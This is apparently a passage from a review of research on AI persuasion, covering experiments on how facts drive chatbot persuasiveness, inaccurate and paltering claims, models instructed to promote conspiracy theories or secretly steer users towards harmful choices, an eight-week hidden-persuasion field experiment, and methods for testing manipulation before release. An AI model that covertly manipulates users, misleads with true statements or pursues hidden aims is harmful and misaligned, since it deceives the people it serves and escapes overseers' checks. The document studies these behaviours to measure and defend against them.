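Hackenburg and colleagues found that, of the instructions they tested, telling the model to supply facts and evidence made it most persuasive. Telling it to use moral reframing or deep canvassing, two techniques that human campaigners use, worked less well than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing means fitting the argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing means drawing out the listener's views at length before arguing.

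The researchers' explanation is information density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. The March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than ten otherwise. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion between all experimental conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

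This evidence is strong but indirect, because the researchers randomised the instructions rather than the number of claims. Telling a model to use facts can also change its tone and the length of its replies. The correlation between claim density and persuasion across instructions was 0.76, but its 95% interval was wide, from 0.05 to 0.99.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments around the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. In the election experiments, participants exchanged a few messages with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Lin and colleagues found that these conversations shifted candidate preferences more than traditional video adverts usually do, and that about a third of the effect remained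 more than a month later. According to a press summary from Nature Asia (2025), facts and evidence, such as arguments about policy, persuaded people more than arguments about a candidate's personality.

### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims with a model that could search the web, after confirming that its ratings largely agreed with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. The conditions that produced the most claims also tended to produce the least accurate ones. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Selecting replies with the reward model lowered the accuracy of open models by about 2 points.

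Falsehoods don't seem to be what persuades people. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, the number of inaccurate ones made no detectable difference to persuasion. Telling one large model to make up information didn't make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. David Rand, who worked on both this study and the voter study, told Science News that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). Models may make inaccurate claims because they have to keep producing facts and run out of good ones.

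If so, a developer could reduce the falsehoods without making the AI much less persuasive. Fine-tuning on successful conversations, which barely affected persuasion, raised accuracy by 4.9 points. Without such effort, highly persuasive conversations can contain many falsehoods. In the 500 conversations that the researchers' statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, the AI shifted people's views by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among those initially opposed. It made 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

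The errors can also be more common on one side. In all three countries where Lin and colleagues studied elections, models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to be truthful. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both studies, Vargiu and Nai (2025) attribute this to imbalances in what the models "know". An average accuracy score would hide this difference, so monitors have to check each side of an issue separately.

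### AI against expert persuaders

If information density drives persuasion, an AI should be more persuasive than even skilled humans, because people can't type facts as quickly. The experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested this in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The human experts competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows each shift relative to a neutral chat.

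| Persuaders | Background | Shift in attitude | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | A representative UK sample | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 selected laypeople | Top performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 career conversations each | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | All semi-finalists or better at major international competitions, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

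The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and done an average of eight hours of paid research. Even so, no individual human had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of humans.

The researchers then invited the debaters back for coaching, and 43 came. Over two four-hour sessions, they practised against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, saw how much each of their conversations had shifted the other person's view, and looked up what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasiveness rose by 1 point, which could be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

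When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed in some conversations, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6 points. Without these limits, it wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The limits also reduced the number of claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned dropped by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat dropped by about half as much.

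This is better evidence for the information explanation than the 2025 correlations, because the researchers directly restricted how much the AI could write. But something besides the number of claims must have helped the debaters. Coaching added 1.6 claims to their conversations, and if that was a 54% increase, they ended up making four or five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive than they were. The results also come from text conversations between strangers, on a platform that stopped people from pasting in prepared answers. A friend, or a canvasser at the door, might do better against an AI.

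Participants were poor judges of accuracy. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. User complaints are therefore a weak way to detect misinformation from a persuasive chatbot.

Most of the effect had faded when the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

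### Getting people to act

A change of opinion matters more if it leads to action. In the last of the expert experiments, the AI was tested against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants talked to one or the other, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers raised them by 7 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations. The sums were also small, so the result is weak evidence about whether someone would give £50 a month.

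*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 participants in total, in which models encouraged people to sign one of eight real UK petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, a participant had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

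The information strategy was among the best at increasing support for a petition, but it was the weakest of eight strategies at getting signatures, adding 16.2 points. Letting the model combine all the strategies added 23.7 points, helping people plan when and how they would act added 21.2, and asking for a small commitment before a larger one added 20.6. Conditions in which people said they had learned more produced larger changes in attitude but not more signatures.

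Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between a condition's effect on attitudes and its effect on petition signing. They could easily have missed a modest relationship, because one experiment had only 15 conditions and the other had eight, and every strategy in the second worked fairly well. But they also found that attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mostly from those who already had. A tester who measures only opinions could therefore overlook a chatbot that is very good at mobilising people who already agree with it.

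### Promoting and debunking conspiracy theories

If people can't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, an AI might promote a false belief as easily as it corrects one. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans to test this. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, such as the claim that the government controls people with aircraft trails. They rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it, and rated their belief again. In the first three experiments, a fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false.

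| Model | Change in belief when promoting | Change in belief when debunking | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

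Standard GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories as readily as the version without safeguards, and nearly as effectively. With both versions, debunking a theory changed beliefs no more on average than promoting it, although debunking produced more very large changes. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people changed their belief by at least 40 points when the model debunked the theory, compared with 7% when it promoted it.

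Instructing the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut the effect of promotion by about 60% but left debunking almost as strong. Part of the reduction came from the 15% of promotion conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory, often because the accurate facts it presented led it to argue against it. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect.

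It managed this by paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, for example by cherry-picking or by placing two true claims side by side so that they imply a false conclusion. Even in the most accurate quarter of standard GPT-4o's conversations, promotion raised belief by 11.5 points. A monitor who checks each claim separately will miss paltering, and also needs to check whether the conclusion is true.

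Anyone who controls the system prompt can also easily remove the instruction, which Costello and colleagues present as a proof of concept. Protection built into the model is harder to get around. In the last experiment, GPT-5.2 had explicit permission to invent evidence but promoted a conspiracy theory as instructed only 21% of the time, compared with 88% to 97% for the other three models. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points.

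Two further results are encouraging. After the first experiment, the AI told people it had misled them and rebutted its own false claims, which left their belief about 6 points lower than when they started. This correction came straight after the conversation, whereas people misled in ordinary use may never receive one. The last experiment also asked people to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they were to share it. Debunking cut the share who would post in favour of the theory by 24 percentage points, while promotion raised it by 9 points at most, an increase that could be due to chance. People seem more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they privately believe, though nobody in the experiment published a post.

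### Hidden aims in everyday choices

People often go to a chatbot for advice rather than a debate, and its aims may be hidden. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about either money, such as which product to buy, or emotional problems, such as how to handle a conflict. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI agent, and rated them again. One agent tried to help, a second secretly aimed to steer them towards a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of aim plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

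In the financial decisions, people switched to a harmful option in 61% of cases with the second agent and 60% with the third, compared with 28% with the helpful one. (The paper's abstract gives 36% for the helpful agent.) In the emotional decisions, they switched in 42% of cases with both the second and third agents and 13% with the helpful one. The list of tactics made no difference to how often people switched, so an operator would need little expertise to get this result beyond giving the model an aim and telling it to keep the aim hidden.

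A company that relied on satisfaction ratings would have approved all three agents. In the financial decisions, 87% of people who talked to the second agent called it helpful, and only 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. More people (29%) mentioned such signs in the agent with the list of tactics, which suggests that obvious techniques can make manipulation easier to notice.

The participants had no money at stake and little reason to check the advice, so the study probably overstates how often people would make the same choices in a shop. By contrast, the covertly persuasive chatbot in the eight-week field experiment had very little effect. The results probably differ partly because Sabour and colleagues' participants came to the agent for help with a choice they did not feel strongly about, whereas the chatbot argued against a view people already held.

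### Why people argue back less

The person's own replies matter as well as what the AI writes. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes experiments conducted with Jung in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

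When people disagree with a chatbot, they let its arguments stand without rehearsing their own. Tomaino attributes this to a belief that an AI can't change its mind. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many said this was because it has no real opinions or because its position is fixed in its code. Someone who disagrees with a friend has a reason to answer, because the friend might be persuaded, but answering a chatbot seems pointless.

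A study of factual beliefs did not find the same effect. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that the AI debunked conspiracy theories just as well when the researchers described it as an expert, implying a human, or made it sound more human. The paper attributes the AI's success to the facts and evidence it supplied. The two results may differ because more evidence is available on one topic than the other. There is little evidence about the best time to exercise, so the outcome may depend on how willing the person is to argue. Facts about conspiracy theories are plentiful and may leave a believer with little to say in reply, whether they think they are talking to a human or an AI.

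The researchers never told people they were talking to a machine, so knowing this can't explain much of the AI's lead over human experts. But its long, instant replies may have discouraged people from arguing by giving them more than they had time to answer.

Beliefs about an AI can also make people harder to persuade. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a study of economic misconceptions, ChatGPT argued for the consensus among academic economists and persuaded people less if they had reason to think it politically biased. Telling users who instructed a chatbot and why might therefore restore more of their scepticism than telling them it is an AI.

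### The dispute over personalisation

Many people fear that AI will use personal data to find the argument that works best on each individual. The best-known evidence for this comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), a study of 900 people. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that GPT-4 with personal information had a 64.4% success rate in that study, and 81.2% higher odds of persuading than a human without such information. These two figures express the same result, because an 81% rise in the odds turns a 50% chance into a 64% chance. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) describes the result as an "81.7% higher chance", which would suggest a rise from 50% to about 91%.

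Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalisation in three ways and found that it had very little effect on persuasion. They added a participant's initial view and reasons to the model's instructions, fine-tuned models on conversations that included personal data such as age, gender, education, political party and trust in AI, and gave such data to the reward model that chose the replies. Personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and no method increased it by more than 1 point. Argyle and colleagues likewise found that messages tailored to the individual were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

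The studies disagree partly because they made different comparisons. The 81% figure comes from comparing an AI that had personal data with a human who didn't, so it combines the advantage of being an AI with the advantage of having the data. Hackenburg and colleagues isolated the effect of personalisation by comparing AI with AI and varying only the data. Their models were also already persuasive without personal data. A chatbot that supplies plenty of facts and responds to what the person says may gain little from knowing their age and party in advance.

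Studies also use "personalization" to mean different things. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) distinguishes three: signalling that a message is meant for the user, giving users information about themselves, and matching the content to what determines their behaviour. A chatbot could do the first by using Tom's name and the third by addressing his worry about the car. Putting his age in the system prompt does not guarantee that the chatbot will do either.

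In both donation experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. Appeals personalised for the recipient raised more money than generic ones only in the second experiment, which the paper suggests matched messages to recipients more closely. If a system's profiles are often wrong, the gains from good matches and the losses from bad ones could cancel out, leaving an average effect near zero.

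The outcome a study measures also matters. Some of the favourable studies asked people how persuasive a message seemed, which *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats as separate from whether their attitude changed. It cites experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language and personality altered people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change what they donated. When attitudes do change, tailoring may help only a little. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* reports that AI-generated political adverts matched to people's personalities were more persuasive than unmatched ones, but the effects on individuals were small.

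The best evidence on AI conversations about politics, from Hackenburg and colleagues, suggests that giving a chatbot a profile of the user makes it only slightly more persuasive. It doesn't show whether the same is true for shopping or health, or for a companion chatbot that can draw on years of private conversations. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that had explicitly tested personalisation.

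Personal data might still help a persuader decide whom to approach. Even if everyone responds to the same arguments, so that tailoring them doesn't help, some people may be easier to persuade than others. Costello and colleagues found that such differences were large. The gap in belief between people who heard the case for a conspiracy theory and those who heard the case against it was 17.5 points among the quarter who were hardest to persuade and 39.1 points among the easiest quarter. Trust in AI was one of the strongest predictors of how easily people were persuaded, while age and political identity were not reliable predictors. A company can probably estimate that trust from how a user has responded to its chatbot's earlier advice, so a monitor should check which users receive persuasive messages as well as what the messages contain.

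## How much influence reaches people in ordinary use

Most people in persuasion experiments have agreed, usually for money, to discuss a subject chosen by a researcher. A customer using a bank's chatbot has made no such agreement, and may never ask about savings, or may skim the answer and soon forget it. To estimate how far a chatbot changes what its users believe, a monitor has to work out how many people see the message, how many pay attention, how far those people shift, how much of the shift lasts, and how many act on it.

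A chatbot's political influence in ordinary use depends on how many people talk to it, how much their views change, how much of that change lasts and whether it affects their votes. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) provide figures for the first three in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They bought adverts on Meta that offered people $1 to talk to a persuasive chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. In a separate survey experiment, a similar conversation raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points a month later. If the people who answered the advert shifted as much as the survey participants, the lasting effect across everyone who saw it would be 0.9% of 5 points, or about 0.04 points. That is roughly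 a three-hundredth of the immediate effect in the survey experiment, but it would still mean 57,000 new supporters if the advert reached 130 million American adults. Chen and colleagues count these supporters as votes, but they measured only survey answers, not how people voted.

### The eight-week field experiment

Velez and colleagues measured several of these steps at once. They built their own chatbot service, with web search and voice chat, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it in the summer of 2026. After participants had four weeks to get used to it, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks.

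The 1,106 people in the control group used an ordinary assistant. The 1,422 people in the stealth group used an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income. The instructions limited it to a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the person was discussing a related topic such as jobs, taxes or automation. The other 632 people used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

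| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations (95% interval) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote, in percentage points (95% interval) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (17 to 25) |
| Typical length of the passages naming basic income | 54 words | 212 words |
| Increase in the sense that the assistant was trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

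The hidden effect was barely statistically significant on the preregistered one-sided test, and none of the seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected it.

The effect was so small partly because basic income rarely came up. The assistant mentioned it in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers then gave all three groups a daily economics story and a list of suggested topics to create more openings. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had seen at least one mention. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks.

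The rarity of the argument explains only part of the result. Velez and colleagues also estimated the effect on people who received the intended argument because of their assignment. They divided the average shift by the increase in the share of people who received the argument, which was 51 percentage points. The estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats offered the fewest, but they shifted no further. A passing remark in a chat about something else may be a weak argument, however often the assistant repeats it.

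The researchers didn't measure how long either effect lasts, because they cancelled a planned follow-up survey when the hidden effect turned out to be small. An earlier pilot on the same service gives some indication. For about a week, the assistant secretly argued that social media is good for mental health, while the researchers paid participants to discuss that subject. Compared with a balanced version, it shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later. About nine weeks after the hidden instructions ended, it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero.

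Some users noticed the hidden persuasion. The stealth group rated the assistant as slightly more biased than the control group did and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by about 0.14 of a point on a five-point scale. But they trusted it as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages. The researchers paid everyone to hold at least ten conversations a week, which may have kept people from leaving. Still, a company that tracked only usage would not have noticed a problem.

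### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot has a million users and its operator wants to increase support for a policy. If eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifts the vote by 1 percentage point across all users, the policy gains 10,000 supporters. If a single open conversation shifts the vote by 21 points among the people who have one, the operator could gain the same number by having one with about 48,000 users, or roughly 5% of them.

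The 5% figure is a rough estimate. The same calculation using standard deviations (0.034 divided by 0.36) gives about 9%. If the true hidden effect on the vote were 3.7 points, the top of its interval, the operator would need to reach 18% of users. If the true effect were zero, even one successful conversation would have a larger effect.

The example also assumes that both effects last equally well. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, but much of the hidden persuasion happened days or weeks before the final survey. In earlier experiments, roughly 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If that applied here, the 21-point effect would shrink to about 8 points, and the operator would have to reach 12% of users to match a hidden effect that stayed at 1 point.

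The assumption most likely to fail is that 5% of users would have the conversation. The Meta advert attracted 0.9% of the people who saw it, even with a payment. At that rate, inviting all one million users to an open debate would gain about 1,900 supporters, far fewer than the 10,000 from hidden persuasion. An operator could start the argument without inviting users first, but users might dislike it. When Velez and colleagues generated openly persuasive replies to messages from the stealth group, a reward model that predicts user preferences scored them 0.41 standard deviations below the hidden versions.

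Other design choices probably made hidden persuasion look stronger in the experiment than it would be elsewhere. The researchers chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views and added features to bring it up. However, they kept the instructions restrained and did not train the model to persuade. A company that used less restrained instructions and trained its model to persuade could probably shift people further, at a higher risk of discovery.

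### Chatbots against campaign adverts

Campaigns already pay to persuade people, so adverts are a useful benchmark. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as videos, including real campaign adverts. Newer models did better in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. The first experiment compared four of the models with adverts. On immigration, the models raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advert. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9.

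The minimum-wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the advert with a blank page. The researchers took the advert's effect from the 2025 study and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants. In both comparisons, participants had to watch the advert or chat with the chatbot. The chats contained far more material, since the typical chatbot wrote 614 words and an advert lasted only 30 to 60 seconds.

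The choice of model mattered less than getting people to talk to one. In the second experiment, the most persuasive model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, shifted opinion by 18.7 points, about 60% more than the 11.8 points for the least persuasive, Grok 4. By comparison, the effect is more than 100 times smaller for an advert that 0.9% of viewers answer than for a survey where everyone chats. The earlier finding that facts persuade best also did not hold for every model. Instructing GPT-5 to rely on information reduced its effect from 20.4 points to 11.0, while the same instruction seemed to make Claude and Grok more persuasive.

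In the 2025 study, Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of persuasion by dividing the cost of one conversation by the 5-point effect that remained after a month. For adverts, they used a price of $50 per thousand views and assumed that an advert in ordinary life has only 1% of its laboratory effect, because the experiment required viewers' attention. The last column of the table shows the results if both adverts and conversations keep 14% of their laboratory effect.

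| How the message reaches people | Cost per view or conversation | Chen and colleagues' cost per persuaded voter | Cost if both keep 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | $100 | $7 |
| Chat, recruited by a Meta advert | $3.68 | $74 | $526 |
| Chat, recruited by a Meta advert offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 | $377 |
| Chat, recruited through the survey site Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | $341 |

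The published comparison favours chatbots because it discounts the effect of adverts by 99% and that of conversations not at all. The remaining 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 academics and campaign professionals the researchers surveyed. The median estimate was 14%, which alone brings the cost of adverts down to $7 per persuaded voter. The experts were not asked about chatbots, so applying 14% to conversations is only an illustration. Some discount is probably right, though, because Chen and colleagues report that Meta users seemed less willing to engage than Prolific participants. The estimate of $48 to $74 is therefore poor evidence that chatbots are the cheaper way to campaign.

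Chatbot campaigns are also hard to expand. Prolific, a platform that recruits people for online studies, has about 110,000 active users in the United States. A chatbot that talked to all of them would gain an estimated 5,500 supporters.

### The case that attention is the bottleneck

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention or changing a view they already hold. By this argument, better models won't help a campaign much, because they improve a step that already works well.

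*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looked for effects in the 2026 US midterm elections and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans did about 90% of that spending, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from 1.7% of them. Foreign influence operations also had limited reach, and none of the five in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread.

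The reply rate is the strongest of this evidence, because it measures the attention step directly and is close to the rate for the Meta advert. The election result is much weaker evidence. An AI-generated advert is still an advert, so its failure reveals little about conversation, and a four-point polling error could easily hide a one-point shift in the other direction. OpenAI began publishing its reports in 2024, so the five operations used much older models.

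*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that politics accounted for about half a percent of US conversations with Claude in April and May 2026, about the same as home furnishing. Only 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. However, the share of conversations that count as political depends heavily on the definition. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for a week in September, when 0.51% of US conversations were about elections or voting but 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Anyone monitoring how many people a hidden political instruction could reach should use the broader figure.

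Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and guesses that AI is overall more persuasive than an average person but less persuasive than an average professional. But Linch also describes a case outside the laboratory, in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. The accounts changed more minds than about 98% of human users. They lied freely, and one posed as a rape victim. People post on that forum to have their views challenged, so the AI already had their attention. The result fits Simon's argument, but it also shows how persuasive AI can be where people come looking for an argument or advice.

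### The case that the effects are real but hard to see

A small average effect can still involve many people. If a chatbot had a billion users, a shift of 1 percentage point would amount to ten million people, and Velez and colleagues accept that effects as small as theirs could matter in a close election. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* makes a similar point about exposure, using the example of Facebook. Its executives used to stress that politics made up only about 6% of what users saw, but many people felt that a platform used by billions could still shape elections through that small share.

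Opinions on basic income are also a poor guide to other kinds of influence. Tadepalli limits the argument to politics and social media, but people seldom discuss politics with a chatbot and often ask it about their own lives. On Velez and colleagues' service, everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5% of conversations, about a hundred times the share for abortion (0.04%). When Tom asks which savings account to choose, he has sought out the advice and is already paying attention, and he may have no existing view to defend. A chatbot with a hidden aim could then have an effect on him closer to the laboratory figures. Users can also grow attached to a companion chatbot over weeks without it arguing for anything.

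People outside the company can also influence users by shaping the sources that a chatbot relies on. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) describes the Ballot Brief, a site that one man built with AI to influence chatbots' answers about the election. In tests by the Washington Post, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its election answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Nobody measured whether those answers changed any votes, but the site reached voters while they were asking about the election. Velez and colleagues did not test this kind of influence, but they acknowledge that it could have larger effects than their hidden instruction.

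Influence can also work without changing anyone's opinion. Jackson and Hendrix (2026) report in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* that Russian operations now mostly try to change what people talk about. Researchers at Clemson University tracked one campaign's fabricated stories about Ukraine's president from social media into Google searches. A survey of beliefs could miss that effect.

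Outside researchers have had few chances to look for this influence in AI companies' records. In 2026, Anthropic let three research groups analyse about 250,000 conversations with Claude. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data. Such records contain what the chatbot wrote and how the user replied, but not what the user believed a month later.

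Even a well-run survey can miss an effect as small as the one Velez and colleagues found. Their estimate of the vote shift came from 2,566 people and had a standard error of 1.36 percentage points, which is larger than the estimated shift. A monitor using the same design would need about 37,000 respondents for an 80% chance of detecting a true 1-point shift. Combining three questions into one scale, as the researchers did for their main result, would reduce that to between 5,000 and 6,000. A smaller survey that finds no effect can rule out one as large as the open conversation's, but it can't rule out hidden persuasion.

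## Testing a model for manipulation before release

Testers can detect a small effect on users' beliefs more easily before a chatbot's release, because they choose the model's instructions, the participants and the comparison group. After release, even a large survey can miss such an effect. Testers should decide before the test what result would delay the launch, because a team with a release date will find it easy to explain away a bad result afterwards.

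### What to measure

Before a developer releases the model that will run the chatbot at Tom's bank, its testers can measure how often the model tries to manipulate people (its propensity), how well those attempts work (its efficacy), or both. Counting manipulative tactics is cheaper, and it detects process harm even when nobody gives in. Measuring efficacy requires real participants, because testers can't otherwise tell whether the tactics work.

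Akbulut and colleagues measured both in Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025. To measure propensity, they looked for eight manipulative cues, which they chose from El-Sayed and colleagues' 2024 scheme after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. The table illustrates each cue with an invented line from the bank's chatbot.

| Cue | Example |
|---|---|
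| Appeal to guilt | "A good father would have done this a year ago." |
| Appeal to fear | "Inflation will wipe out everything you have." |
| Othering and maligning | "Only lazy people leave money in a current account." |
| Doubt about the person's surroundings | "The newspapers won't tell you the truth about savings." |
| Doubt about the person's own perception | "You're misremembering what the last repair cost." |
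| False promise | "This account will pay for her university." |
| Social conformity pressure | "Everyone on your street has switched." |
| False urgency or scarcity | "The rate may vanish tonight." |

The list leaves out flattery, pleas to stay in the conversation, and the misleading selection of true facts, so a low count doesn't rule out any of them.

To measure efficacy, the researchers asked participants to rate their view from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. If the AI argued against a participant's first view, they counted a flip when the person crossed 50. If it argued for that view, they counted the belief as strengthened when the person moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so someone who started at 60 had to reach 80. Under these cut-offs, a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip but a move from 60 to 79 doesn't count as strengthening, so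 testers should also report the average shift.

The researchers also gave people a chance to act on their views, in ways that differed between the three domains they studied.

| Domain | What people judged | Action without money | Action with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | A national policy, such as police use of live facial recognition | Signing a petition | Donating part of their bonus |
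| Finance | How to split an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one | Asking to see a financial adviser | Staking an extra bonus on their chosen split |
| Health | Which of two food supplements to prefer | Asking to consult a health adviser | Giving up part of their bonus for a trial supply |

The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants so at the end. They kept the stakes low because causing real harm in an experiment would be unethical. Someone who stakes a £1 bonus may be much more careful with their savings, so even the behavioural measures are only a rough guide to outcome harm.

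### Four ways to test

Gausen ranks the main methods by complexity and the resources they need. Testers can use four of them before release, but analyzing real chat logs has to wait until afterward.

| Method | Cost | Realism | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal tests | Lowest | Low, because the tester makes a blunt request | Manipulation that nobody asked for |
| Simulated conversations | Low | Moderate, because a model plays the user | Whether a real person would change their mind |
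| Expert red teaming | Higher, because it takes specialists' time | Moderate, because the experts are trying to cause trouble | How often ordinary users would meet the behaviour |
| Randomised trials | Highest | Highest of the four | Slow effects, serious harm and people too vulnerable to recruit |

A refusal test gives the model a request it should decline, such as frightening pensioners into moving their savings, and records whether it complies. Developers can run the test automatically after every change to the model. But a bank that wanted more fixed accounts would probably instruct the model to promote them, which it has no reason to refuse. The harm would come from how the model promoted the accounts, which a refusal test doesn't measure.

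Benchmarks for dark patterns test how a model responds to ordinary requests. Kran and colleagues' DarkBench (2025) has 660 prompts in six categories, including sycophancy and user retention, and uses other models to grade the replies. Its retention prompts test whether a chatbot presents itself as the user's friend, which makes it easy to compare relationship-seeking in two versions of a model. But each test is a single prompt and reply, so it can't show how a companion responds when someone says goodbye after a long chat. Testers worried about retention should add scripted farewells at the end of longer conversations.

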